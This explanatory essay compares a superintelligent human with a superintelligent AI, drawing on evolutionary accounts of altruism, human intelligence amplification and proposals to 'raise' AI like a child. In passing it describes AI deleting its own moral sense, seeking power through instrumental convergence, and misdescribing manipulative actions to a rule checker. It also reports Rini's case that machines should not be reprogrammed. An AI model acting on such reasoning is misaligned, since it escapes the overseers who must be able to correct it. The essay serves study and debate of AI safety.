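# Would human moral instincts make a superintelligence safe? Evolved motives, self-modification and the comparison with a child

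## The superintelligent baby and the question it raises

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Most people who write about the dangers of such a mind are thinking of an artificial intelligence (AI). Some of them propose raising human intelligence instead, by genetic or other means, until people themselves approach that level. A superintelligent person would have a human brain and might therefore have human feelings that a machine might lack, including those that make killing repugnant to most people. Writers on AI safety disagree about whether this difference would make the person safer, and their disagreement involves questions about evolution, psychology and how AI systems learn.

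### A baby with an IQ in the thousands

One version of the comparison appears in *Would you kill a superintelligent baby?*, a short post on LessWrong, an internet forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. The post is undated but was online by October 2025. It asks readers to imagine a baby with human parents and ordinary needs, but an IQ in the thousands. The rest of humanity would be like ants compared to it, and it would get better at reasoning and manipulation as it grew. Readers must decide at its birth whether to kill it. The baby is a metaphor for an early artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, which may also look harmless and dependent at first. Killing the baby stands for shutting down the project while someone still can.

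The IQ of 1,000 is figurative. Test makers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. A score of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the average, and no population could include anyone with a comparable score.

Readers may choose among three answers to whether the baby should be killed: yes, because the risk is too great; no, because the baby is a human being with a right to live; or no, because even extreme intelligence is not necessarily hostile. Few commenters accepted the question as posed. One declined to answer because each option tied a verdict to a reason, and added that intuitions are a poor guide to a case so far from ordinary life. The same commenter asked how anyone would know that the infant was so intelligent and what else they would know about its character, and pointed out that killing an existing child is very different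 from opposing research that might produce one. Another reader complained that the post made too many assumptions without arguing for them, and a third stopped reading after concluding that an AI had written it. Someone defending the post insisted in reply that people can reason about such a case, and that the usual reasoning of AI safety leads to killing the baby.

So the thread isn't evidence of what people in general would choose. The list of answers is more instructive because it leaves out an obvious reason to answer no, which is that a human infant would grow up with human feelings and would probably not want to destroy anyone. The answer about rights refers to the baby's humanity but includes no prediction of how the baby will behave. The answer about intelligence does include a prediction, but one that applies equally to a machine.

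The post also mixes two questions, whether the baby is dangerous and whether it has a right to live. A person with a deadly contagious disease is dangerous and still has every right to live. Someone could likewise refuse to kill the baby while expecting it to do terrible harm. Only the question of danger bears on whether a superintelligent human would be safer than a superintelligent machine, and the baby's humanity matters to that question as evidence of what the baby would come to want.

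### The argument in premises

The answer depends on a claim about moral psychology, meaning the feelings, motives and ways of judging that produce human moral behaviour. Moral psychology is different from knowing what is right. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of human sociopaths, who may be intelligent and well aware of moral rules but have no inclination to follow them.

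Most people have this inclination, and a common explanation is evolutionary. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) traces morality to care for offspring and to social instincts that all mammals share; the bond between mother and young gradually widened to include mates, kin and groups. In *Against Coercion* (2026), the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya gives a similar account, in which a moral sense helped small groups of clever primates cooperate while they raised very demanding children.

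Put in order, the argument for the safety of the superintelligent human runs as follows:

1. Human intelligence develops together with social motives such as care, empathy, guilt, attachment and the desire for approval (protective motives, for short).
2. Protective motives rule out exterminating humanity.
3. An AI has no protective motives, or can remove any that it has.
4. Therefore a superintelligent human would be safer than a superintelligent AI.

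The usual argument against expecting a sufficiently intelligent AI to become moral by itself is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers, gives the example of a superintelligence whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can within a year. Greater intelligence would make it better at calculating pi, but that improvement would not make it care about people. The thesis is about what is possible and leaves open which goals real AI systems will have.

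Some moral realists, who believe in objective moral truths, doubt it. If such truths resemble mathematical ones, a powerful mind might discover and act on them. Sekatskaya thinks this gives humans and AIs "a decent chance" of agreeing about values, but also points out that an agent can recognise an obligation and still break it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* adds that the true morality might not favour humans. An AI devoted to the worst-off members of society could eventually leave people outside the social contract, much as people leave out livestock.

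Supporters of the argument sometimes overlook that the orthogonality thesis applies to humans too. If intelligence does not produce good motives in a machine, it does not produce them in a child either. The child's supposed safety has to come from other things that develop in a human brain alongside intelligence, and sociopaths show that these do not always develop.

The argument also bears on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals and behaviour fit what people intend or value. *Superintelligence FAQ* gives the example of a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer and launches the world's nuclear missiles, since a planet without people has no cancer. The machine may understand that nobody wanted this, but its goal is only to end cancer. A human researcher given the same instruction would weigh it against many other concerns without being told to. If the argument is sound, much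 of the alignment problem is already solved for a superintelligent human.

*Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this to its limit by claiming that biological superintelligence would avoid the alignment problem entirely if it came before AGI. The proposal covers brain implants, genetically enlarged brains, and even software that simulates a human brain closely enough to behave intelligently. Since software counts, the supposed safety must come from the way a human brain works rather than from biological tissue.

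### Who denies what

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) gives the most pessimistic view of the machine in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). Byrnes argues that social instincts from evolution keep humans from being ruthless. He says a superintelligent AI would lack these instincts by default, and nobody yet knows how to supply an equivalent.

*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, another LessWrong essay, reaches a similar preference for humans without relying on any particular list of motives. It assumes that an entity's values depend fairly smoothly on how the entity is made, and that people who grow up in present societies have pretty good values. If so, somewhat modified people growing up in somewhat modified societies would have pretty good values too. But smoothness only implies that small changes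 to people have small effects on their values, and the child with an IQ in the thousands would be a large change. The essay's preference also does not rest on safety alone. It regards a future in which enhanced humans killed everyone else as very bad, but still as a human future, and counts that in its favour.

Some critics of the argument doubt that protective motives would survive the enhancement. In a LessWrong discussion, also titled *Biological superintelligence*, one contributor compares a radical upgrade of the brain to an experience stronger than any psychoactive drug. Preserving the person's values and character would then be a separate problem, closely related to the one that arises when an AI improves itself.

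Others deny that human motives rule out atrocity. On Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan answered the worry that AI is "not automatically nice" by asking what creature is, and added that humanity certainly is not. This counts against the premise, since "rule out" is a strong claim, but it weakens the conclusion less because the conclusion is only comparative. A superintelligent human could still be the safer choice if protective motives only made extermination much less likely.

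The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, attacks the comparison. Millidge argues that humans have selfish drives for power and status, that some of them scheme and betray, and that great power tends to corrupt them. Developers can also inspect, copy, retrain and roll back an AI, which nobody can do to a person. Millidge also disputes the claim that an AI must lack human values. In Millidge's view, the morals that people most want an AI to have are largely cultural and pass between people through language, so a language model, which learns by predicting human text, can learn them. If Millidge is right on both points, the conclusion should be reversed, because the enhanced humans are the greater danger.

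The behaviour of language models divides the field more widely. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, by Byrnes, describes a culture clash. One side expects future AIs to seek power ruthlessly. The other observes that humans and language models can plainly behave otherwise, and accuses the first of abstract theorising. Sekatskaya accepts that AI can acquire something like a human moral sense from human data and training, and that an AI in control of its own servers could delete that moral sense far faster than people can rewire their brains. But she denies that it would necessarily want to, so she disagrees with the pessimists about self-modification, an agent's deliberate change of its own program or motives. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* makes a more practical proposal, which is to build empathy into AI from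 the start. If that worked, an AI without protective motives would be a design failure rather than an inevitable outcome.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because an AI without care or guilt is dangerous only if something would lead it to harm people. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry presents a critique he wrote with fellow philosopher Simon Friederich. It responds to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that AIs will become selfish as evolved creatures did. If living things are selfish because of natural selection, a machine without that history might lack motives for conquest as well as for kindness. Those who expect conflict anyway usually appeal to instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and survival.

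### Three uses of the word "child"

Part of the confusion arises because people in this debate use the word "child" in three ways. The superintelligent baby combines all three. It is a gifted human, it represents a young AI that needs guidance, and its IQ is supposed to convey how clever that AI might become.

Taken literally, the child is an exceptionally gifted human, which is what advocates of human intelligence amplification, the raising of human intelligence by biological or technical means, have in mind. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* aims for many people with cognitive ability seven standard deviations above the average, an IQ of 205, which about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. It advises against going further, because changing the process that creates humans carries many risks. Millidge considers scores in the 300s or higher, from repeated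 selection among embryos, but warns that such extrapolations are shaky. These children differ greatly from one another, and all of them are far less intelligent than the baby on LessWrong. The case for inherited human feelings is strongest at 205, because the child's brain would still be recognisably the product of ordinary human genes.

They could also be dangerous without being hostile. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, discusses the worry that having more very clever people would mean more people could build a misaligned AGI. Benson-Tilsen thinks amplifying human intelligence helps on balance. But a kind and brilliant researcher could still do enormous harm by mistake, and protective motives would do little to prevent it.

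In a quite different version of the comparison, the AI is a child that somebody must bring up. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes a humanoid robot running AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns to collect as much reward as possible. The robot's reward would combine its "well-being", such as its battery level and the condition of its body, with reward and punishment from teachers. The young of higher animals need nurturing because they lack the innate skills to survive alone, and the robot would need a teacher for the same reason, since its battery would otherwise run out. But this dependence is a weak likeness to a child, because the teacher is a source of reward for the robot and nothing in the design corresponds to a child's attachment to a parent.

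Scott Viteri extends the comparison in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, imagining an AI that has a loving family and must learn to play well with its peers. He argues that for a sufficiently capable AI, such training would matter more than the fact that it runs on transistors. A commenter on the essay objected that most children don't have to be made to play together, because their brains, like those of many other animals, have a drive to play. An upbringing works on motives that are already there, and the premise about machines puts in doubt whether an AI would have any.

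Finally, writers use children as a yardstick for AI's ability. *Superintelligence FAQ* recounts that in 1997 the best program for the board game Go won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an eleven-stone head start. In March 2016 a program beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Go programs thus went from "dumber than children" to better than any human in under twenty years, without ever acquiring a child's wish for approval or a child's temper. Saying that an AI is as clever as a child of a certain age describes its performance and gives no information about what it wants.

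## The case that human intelligence comes with motives that protect humanity

Much of the case for trusting a superintelligent human rests on the evolutionary history of feelings such as a child's wish for approval. The strongest version, which doesn't assume that clever people are good, holds that humans inherited social feelings from much less intelligent ancestors and that human intelligence developed around those feelings. On this view, a still more intelligent human would have them too.

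### Darwin's account of conscience

In the second edition of *The Descent of Man* (1874), Charles Darwin called it highly probable that any animal with well-marked social instincts, including affection between parents and offspring, "would inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" if it became as intelligent as a human.

Darwin explained how a social animal would develop a conscience as it became more intelligent. Social animals enjoy one another's company, feel some sympathy for their companions and help them. A more intelligent animal also remembers what it has done and why. Hunger and the desire for revenge are strong while they last, but they pass and are then hard to recall vividly, whereas the social feelings are always present. An animal that has wronged a companion to satisfy a passing desire will later remember that desire only faintly but still feel sympathy, and the contrast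 will make it miserable. It will then resolve to act differently in future, which Darwin called conscience. Language then lets the group tell each member what it expects, and habit makes compliance easier.

His best illustration is the swallow. Late in autumn the urge to migrate can overcome the maternal instinct, so that swallows fly south and leave their young to die in the nest. If a swallow had a human memory, then once she arrived and the urge to migrate ended, she would be unable to stop picturing her nestlings dying of cold and hunger.

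Darwin's claim is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because he held that intellect produces a conscience only in an animal that already has social instincts. An intelligent machine without those instincts would have no basis for remorse. But the claim also supports a stronger conclusion than believers in the superintelligent child usually draw. If conscience comes from memory and reflection acting on sympathy, a mind with a better memory and more foresight might have a stronger conscience than ordinary people.

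That hope depends on the competing desires being short-lived, as hunger is but ambition often isn't. Darwin admitted that the wish for another man's property is about as persistent as any desire. He answered that the satisfaction of having something is usually weaker than the desire for it, so a successful thief wonders why he stole it. He also conceded that a person will feel no keen regret if, looking back, his bad desire still seems as strong as the social instinct. A superintelligent person with a lifelong desire to rule might be in that position.

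Darwin did not expect every intelligent social animal to arrive at human morality. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. They would still have a conscience, and would feel they had done wrong if they let a brother live. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would surely look for a milder solution. Darwin doubted it, since humans had themselves resorted to infanticide. His evidence came from travellers' reports about "savages" that carry the prejudices of his time, but the example does not depend on them. It shows that a mind can be intelligent, social and conscientious and still regard killing as a duty. The argument for the superintelligent child therefore needs specifically human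 social instincts, and giving a machine social drives of just any kind might not make it safe.

### How selection can favour helping others

The social instincts are puzzling, because helping others puts the helper at a disadvantage. A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call warns its group but draws the predator's attention to itself. According to Samir Okasha's entry *Biological Altruism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, biologists call such behaviour altruistic when it lowers the animal's expected number of offspring and raises that of others. Darwin suggested that tribes with many altruists would defeat other tribes. Most biologists came to think this explanation weak in the 1960s, because selfish members of an altruistic tribe benefit from the altruists' sacrifices without making any themselves, and so leave more offspring than the altruists.

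A simple model in the encyclopedia shows that altruism can evolve if its benefits go disproportionately to other altruists. Organisms meet in pairs and receive payoffs in units of reproductive fitness. Two altruists get 11 each, and two selfish organisms get 5 each. When an altruist meets a selfish organism, the altruist gets 0 and the selfish one gets 20. If half the population is altruistic and pairs form at random, altruists average 5.5 and selfish organisms 12.5, so altruism dies out. If organisms always meet their own type, altruists get 11 and selfish organisms only 5, so altruism spreads. With the population evenly divided, altruists do better only if more than about 77% of their partners are also altruists.

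Kinship is the most important way of achieving this. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping can spread if the helper's relatives benefit enough, since they are likely to carry copies of the same gene. In *Relatedness and altruism*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch states the condition, known as Hamilton's rule, as

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness is the probability that the two share a given gene through common descent. It is 1/2 for full siblings and for parent and child, and 1/8 for cousins.

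Suppose a gene leads its bearer to give up one offspring (c = 1) so that a sibling can have three more (b = 3). Then rb is 1.5, which is more than c, so selection favours the gene. If the recipient is a cousin, rb is only 0.375 and selection works against the gene. The cousin would have to gain more than eight offspring to justify the same sacrifice, and for a complete stranger, with r = 0, no benefit would be large enough. Biologists still argue about how generally such a simple rule holds, but its main prediction is well supported. For example, birds that help at another pair's nest are much more likely to help relatives.

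Parental care is the most familiar protective motive. It lasts unusually long in humans, because children depend on others for food well into their teens. Darwin thought the other social instincts probably grew out of the affection between parents and young.

Reciprocity can favour helping between unrelated animals. Vampire bats die if they go more than a couple of days without food, and a bat that has fed will regurgitate blood for a hungry member of its group. Bats share mostly with close associates and with those that have recently shared with them. Such exchanges work if the animals meet repeatedly and can refuse to help cheats. They usually need to recognise individuals to do this, although Okasha (2013), in *Notes to Biological Altruism*, points out that an animal with only one or a few partners in its lifetime could manage without that ability. Because the helper gains over its lifetime,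 reciprocity isn't altruism by the strict definition.

None of this quite explains why humans cooperate so much more than other apes. The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks the reason is that early humans could no longer feed themselves alone. In *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (2012), Tomasello, Melis and colleagues compare the situation to a stag hunt. Each hunter can catch a hare alone, but only hunters who work together can catch a stag, which feeds everyone better. Once people depended on such joint efforts, each had a stake in keeping potential partners alive. The condition for helping resembles Hamilton's rule:

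sB > C

Here s, the helper's stake in the other person, replaces relatedness. In an example the paper calls a bit fanciful, another person's survival will make me a successful enough forager to have 1.3 more offspring. I then gain by helping that person even if helping means having 1.2 fewer offspring. They don't have to return the favour, because I benefit when we next hunt together.

Choosing foraging partners would have strengthened the effect. As Tomasello explained in Scientific American, people who tried to keep all the food for themselves went hungry because nobody would forage with them.

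Experiments with apes and children give this account some support. Researchers gave pairs of chimpanzees a board of food that they could pull in only by working together. The chimpanzees often managed it when the food lay in two piles, one in front of each animal. When it lay in a single pile, the dominant chimpanzee often took everything, its partner lost interest and the pair stopped cooperating. Three-year-old children cooperated readily in both conditions. In another experiment, three-year-olds shared rewards more equally when they had earned them together, but chimpanzees did not. These results show that the difference between the species appears early, but they can't separate inheritance from learning, because three-year-olds have already had a good deal of upbringing.

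Other researchers give more weight to shared child care, in which infants had to win the attention of adults other than their mothers. Tomasello and a colleague later combined the two explanations, but the philosopher Ronald Planer argues that the combined model has serious problems of its own. The argument about superintelligence doesn't depend on which account is right, because in all of them humans evolved to care about particular people, such as relatives, carers and partners.

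### Why evolved care is not disguised selfishness

Evolutionary explanations like these can make kindness look fake. If care for a sibling spread because it helped copies of a gene, perhaps it is really self-interest, and a sufficiently intelligent person would see through it.

This confuses the cause of a motive with its object. Parental love may have evolved because loving parents left more descendants, but its object is the child, not the parent's genes, which most parents in history had never heard of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Elliott Sober's argument that natural selection may even favour sincere care. If good care of children is an advantage, parents who really want their children to do well should pass on more of their genes than parents who only pretend to.

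Evolved motives to care for others can also extend to people who don't help spread the carer's genes. Kin selection doesn't require animals to recognise their kin. A bird that feeds whatever chick is in its nest will usually be feeding its own, and cuckoos exploit this by laying their eggs in other birds' nests. Human parents who adopt are often raising a child who shares none of their recent ancestry and will probably never repay them in a way that helps them reproduce.

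The distinction is especially important for a superintelligent person, who would not need ordinary people as hunting partners and could expect few useful favours from them, so s in the inequality above would fall almost to zero. Care would then end if it were a calculation of advantage, but if it is a feeling about other people, their uselessness is no reason to stop caring, just as parents don't stop loving a child who will never be able to support them.

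Some of what keeps people cooperative would last less well. Tomasello and colleagues give concern for reputation a large role, and a person whom nobody could punish or shun would have less reason to fear a bad reputation. Guilt is more promising because it can operate when nobody is watching. In their example, someone takes honey that others need and enjoys having it, but still feels guilty. They interpret guilt as a punishment that people inflict on themselves, in the name of the group, after making its norms their own. But guilt enforces whatever norms the person has absorbed. Sincere motives also aren't necessarily good, since the desires for revenge and status evolved too and people feel them just as sincerely.

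### Benson-Tilsen's enhanced children

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who once worked on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has applied these ideas most fully to enhanced humans. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), he concluded after seven years that neither he nor anyone else alive was smart enough to work out how to keep AI from destroying humankind. He now wants to bring about the birth of people who are smart enough to do so.

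In exchanges with critics on LessWrong, Benson-Tilsen has argued that the comparison with AI is badly misleading. Humans, with or without edited genes, come with fear, love, care, empathy, guilt and language. They also have a stomach, bodily sensations and the older parts of the brain that help determine what people want. Genetic engineering would change this inheritance only slightly, so the new people would start out with values close to those of existing people. They would also have ordinary human corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction. Benson-Tilsen describes this as an openness to working out shared values with others, not as a guarantee of safety.

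Childhood would also help. An enhanced baby would depend on adults for years and learn much of what it knew from the people around it. They would have loved it, told it off and argued with it for a long time before it could do anything remarkable. This answers the objection that upbringing only works on motives that are already present, because an enhanced baby would have those motives.

This argument is more convincing for modest changes than for large ones, because the protective motives depend on how the brain is organised, and a sufficiently drastic enhancement could damage them unintentionally. A commenter who had studied ways of enlarging the brain told Benson-Tilsen about experiments that gave mice extra neurons. The animals' brains became badly disordered, and the mice, which are normally social, were unusually antisocial and aggressive. Benson-Tilsen replied that increasing human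 intelligence by 15 standard deviations might well have similar results, and that this was one reason to aim for about seven.

Benson-Tilsen has also looked for weaknesses in his own case. *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) lists every reason he can think of why human intelligence amplification might make an AI catastrophe more likely, including some he doesn't believe. His definition of intelligence leaves out kindness, so a method that raised intelligence would not necessarily raise kindness. Very intelligent children would also be unlike the children whom societies have learned to bring up, so adults might be worse at teaching them values, giving them sympathy and suitable friends, and noticing when they lied. The children might become antisocial if the public turned against them. He compares the result to a three-year-old who suddenly acquires an adult's strength, which would be disastrous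 unless the child also acquired an adult's self-control.

These worries undermine the part of the case that relies on childhood. Dependence on adults makes a child safer only if the adults can still teach it something, which becomes less certain the further the child surpasses them.

### Good motives and limited power

Some of Benson-Tilsen's reasons for confidence concern practical limits rather than motives. A human brain has to fit inside a skull. A person has one pair of hands and one voice, and can probably follow little more than one train of thought at a time. Nobody can copy a person or reprogram their own neurons by thinking about them. Enhanced children would take about two decades to grow up, and researchers could raise intelligence in small steps and check the results before going further. Even a genius would need help from many other people to achieve anything on a large scale,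 and those people could refuse.

These limits would restrain a cruel genius as well as a kind one, so in that respect they are more dependable than love or guilt. They are a large part of why Benson-Tilsen is confident that a few very clever children could not threaten humanity as a rapidly self-improving AI could. One of his critics answered that enhanced people might find and befriend each other, and would then not be acting alone. *HIA and X-risk part 2* includes a similar worry, that a close community of such people might all make the same mistakes and fail to correct one another. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* he had argued that a moral majority usually keeps dangerous minorities under control, but that this would continue only if the technology were widely available, because a small group with sole access could escape that control.

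However, nobody could count on a superintelligence having these limits. A person with an IQ of 205 would still have one skull and two hands, but a superintelligence or its makers would probably have found a way around such restrictions. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, also by Benson-Tilsen, acknowledges this in its discussion of brain emulation, the simulation of a scanned human brain on a computer. An emulation would not have to fit into a skull, and its operators could copy it and speed it up.

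It would also be the method most likely to distort the person's values, so the protective motives are least secure on the most direct human route to superintelligence. The structures beneath the cortex have much to do with what people want, and they are harder to model accurately than the cortex because they are more varied. Engineers might reproduce the person's reasoning correctly but not their feelings.

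Biological limits provide considerable safety with somewhat enhanced people, even if some of them turn out badly. They provide very little with a baby whose IQ is in the thousands, so the case for its safety has to rest on motives alone.

### Starting from a mind with acceptable motives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general strategy augmentation in *Superintelligence* (2014). It means taking a system whose motives are already acceptable and making it more intelligent, instead of designing motives from nothing. Bostrom noted that this does not help with an AI built from scratch, which has no acceptable motives to start from. It could work for biological enhancement or brain emulation, where the starting point is a person. He also warned that evolved human motives are complicated and poorly understood, and that they might not survive an enormous increase in intelligence.

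Augmentation is most attractive when the person is an adult, because an adult has a record of past behavior. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a LessWrong post about enhancement through brain-computer interfaces, proposes choosing people with long careers of helping others, a good understanding of their own minds, and friends and relatives who speak well of them in interviews. It also proposes enhancing several people together, so that nobody becomes superintelligent alone and drifts in a strange direction. The post acknowledges that this still requires trusting somebody to be good.

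Genetic methods promise the most for embryos, but an embryo has no record from which others could judge its motives. Its parents can only hope that it will be kind and bring it up with that aim. Adults' motives are easier to judge, but genetic methods promise less for them. Benson-Tilsen's overview puts the optimistic limit for editing the genes of adult brains at two or three standard deviations, because much of the brain's development is over by then, and expects that only changes made before birth will reach seven. Brain implants might eventually help adults more, but the overview estimates that they would need over a million connections to make a major difference, and existing ones provide fewer than ten thousand.

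### From the group to the species

Even if the protective motives survived enhancement, they would have to extend to all of humanity. Hamilton's rule explains care for relatives, and reciprocity and shared foraging explain care for partners. None of these processes required anyone to care about humanity as a whole, and for most of human evolution nobody knew even roughly how many other humans there were.

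Darwin wrote that near-constant war between neighbouring tribes was no objection to calling humans social, because the social instincts "never extend to all the individuals of the same species". Tomasello and colleagues similarly argue that, in the second step of the evolution of human cooperation, groups grew larger and competed with one another, and people came to identify with their own group and favour its members over outsiders. On their account, competition between groups helped make people so cooperative within them.

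Defenders of the argument have two reasonable replies. One is that evolved feelings often extend beyond the situations that produced them, as adoption shows. Some evolutionary psychologists explain kindness to strangers this way. They argue that altruism evolved in small groups, mostly of relatives, and that people now feel it even toward those they will never meet again. In economic experiments, people routinely give part of a windfall to someone they don't know.

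The other reply is Darwin's own view that reason widens sympathy. Once small tribes have joined into a nation, its members must already care about people they have never met, and then "only an artificial barrier" keeps their sympathy from extending to everyone. If so, a more intelligent person should find the barrier easier to remove. But Darwin added that great differences in appearance or habits make the process very slow. A superintelligent person would differ from everyone else more than any two nations have differed from each other, and might not think of ordinary people as their own kind.

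Sympathy could also become too broad. A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* worried that as a mind grew, its general kindness might turn into a form of utilitarianism, the view that one should produce as much well-being as possible. It might then use the matter in people's bodies to make a larger number of happier beings. The commenter would rather choose someone with a history of keeping promises even when that required sacrifice, and have them promise to look after the people who already exist. The post's author replied that a mind developed from kindness would probably not kill people, since killing is not kind to most of them. That is plausible, but it assumes the person would still understand kindness as people do now.

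Giving away part of a windfall in an experiment is also weak evidence, because so little is at stake. It shows that people care somewhat about strangers, but the argument works only if they care enough to outweigh whatever a superintelligent person might gain by getting rid of them. Caring only about family and friends would offer some protection, since killing all of humanity would mean killing them too. But a person with only those attachments could keep their family and friends alive and still have no strong reason to spare the other eight billion.

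## The dispute over comparing an AI with a child

A child gets even these limited attachments from both inheritance and upbringing. An AI has no comparable inheritance, but its developers control its upbringing far more closely than any parent controls a child's. Several writers have therefore suggested that people could raise a machine to be good. Critics reply that upbringing works on children only because of what children inherit.

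### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing (1950) wanted a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation. He suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it, which he thought would be quicker than programming the machine directly. He estimated that direct programming might take sixty people fifty years if they worked at his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day and discarded none of their work.

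Turing hoped that a child's brain resembled a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He proposed teaching one child machine, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another. He compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could design a change to correct it.

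Part of the education would consist of rewards and punishments. The machine would become less likely to repeat whatever came just before a punishment signal, and more likely to repeat whatever came before a reward. Turing added that this did not assume that the machine had feelings. He also noted that if the teacher had no other way to communicate, the amount of information reaching the pupil could not exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to guess the words of a poem, and was hit for every wrong guess, would take many blows before learning it. The teacher would therefore also need another way to give instructions, such as language.

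Turing wanted to produce intelligence and did not ask whether the educated machine would be kind. The answer depends largely on whether he was right to compare a child's brain to a mostly blank notebook. If the brain contains little mechanism, a machine with equally little could gain as much from a good upbringing as a child does. But if a child's lessons work on a lot of existing mechanism, including motives, the same lessons would have nothing to work on in a blank machine.

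### Raising a language model

Developers usually train a language model to predict an enormous amount of text before they train it in how to behave. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, compare this later training to putting lipstick on a pig. Attackers get around it easily, and even well-meant further training can undo it. Aydin and colleagues would rather bring up a model like a child, with values in its training text from the beginning.

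To do this, Aydin and colleagues would rewrite the training text. The model would read an account by an "I" who is reading *Moby Dick* today, instead of the novel alone. Facts about forestry might come from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the forest. Simple definitions of honesty would come early, historical cases of corruption later, and hard dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law last. They expect the constant "I" to tie the model's skills to its values, so that it could not easily use one without the other. There are far too many texts for people to rewrite, so existing language models would do most of the rewriting.

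Aydin and colleagues present no experiments, and they accept that their proposal may not solve alignment by itself. Their claim about order has some support. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) points out that conventional training shuffles the texts and so destroys any information in their sequence. It also cites earlier work in which a model learned faster when researchers changed only the order of its examples, though this does not show that order can improve a model's values.

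Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, trace this idea back to Turing and add explicit rules that a program can check. Each rule has a priority, for example 100 for protecting life and 50 for truthfulness. For every action that an AI is considering, the program counts violations at each level:

V_p(a) = the number of rules with priority p that action a violates

To compare two actions, the program finds the highest priority at which their totals differ and chooses the action with the lower total there. In one example, an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth endangers a life, so V_100 = 1 and V_50 = 0, while lying gives V_100 = 0 and V_50 = 1. The program chooses the lie because its total at priority 100 is lower, so it needs no special rule about when lying is acceptable. If two actions have the same totals at every priority, the program reports that it cannot decide,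 and the system can ask a person.

The scheme is less reassuring about catastrophes because it counts every violation as 1, however bad. An action that endangers one person therefore ties at priority 100 with an action that endangers everyone, and a lesser rule such as privacy could decide between them. The results also depend heavily on the settings. The example program treats non-discrimination as an absolute rule but not the protection of life, so it would endanger someone's life to avoid discriminating. Drechsler and Plump call the scheme intentionally simple, do not present their ordering as universal, and mention measures of risk as a possible refinement.

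They also acknowledge a problem that refinement would not remove. Before the program can apply the rules, something has to describe each action to it. If the AI describes a manipulative conversation as harmless, the program will approve it even while applying the rules correctly. Recognising manipulation takes the kind of judgement that parents hope a child will develop, and the formal rules depend on the AI already having it.

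### Machines as teenagers and as descendants

In *Raising good robots* (2017), the philosopher Regina Rini is more interested in how people should treat thinking machines. She considers the view that moral truth is independent of human nature. On this view, a machine should follow the truth even where people disagree with it, and a driverless car might have to drown its owner's two children to avoid killing three others. But people with flawed moral views couldn't tell whether a machine had surpassed them or gone badly wrong. Rini imagines robots that protect sofas as carefully as babies and can't make anyone understand why, so people would probably switch them off.

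Rini then considers the view that morality grows out of a creature's own nature. If so, human morality doesn't fit a machine, and a machine that had learned it might one day ask its makers why they had made it that way. The makers would have to answer that doing so was useful and safe for them. Rini thinks the machine could reasonably see this as oppression.

She proposes treating intelligent machines as parents treat teenagers. The machines would start with human norms and gradually form their own opinions. People should argue with them but not reprogram them, as long as the machines can give reasons that people can at least understand. Only an obvious and immediate danger would justify stepping in.

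Rini does not predict that machines brought up like this will stay friendly, and she accepts that they may reach moral decisions no human finds acceptable. Parents can tolerate a teenager's strange convictions partly because teenagers have little power, whereas a superintelligence would have a great deal. It could probably find an intelligible reason for almost anything, and by the time the danger was obvious and immediate, it might be too late to stop it.

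In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, a 2023 essay for the magazine Quillette, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people evolved to fear strange and powerful rivals, and that AI wrongly sets off this fear. He defines a person's "genes" broadly, as whatever shapes the behaviour of that person and their descendants. For at least ten thousand years, he says, most of these have been cultural. He argues that people are now passing them on to AIs, which makes AIs literally their descendants, and that natural selection does not favour fighting one's descendants. Hanson compares the fear to keeping everyone on Earth in case space settlers one day outnumber those who stay behind.

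A fear can have a primitive origin and still be justified, as the fear of snakes often is. It also doesn't matter much what natural selection favours, since parents can love their children without loving whatever else carries their traits forward. And people who worry about AI mostly worry that it will kill them and the children they already have, which it could do even if it were their descendant.

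Hanson says that people are giving AIs tendencies to express and value love, friendship, law and democracy. If true, this would be reassuring whether or not AIs count as descendants. The main objection to the comparison with a child is that such tendencies do not pass so easily from one kind of mind to another.

### The detached lever

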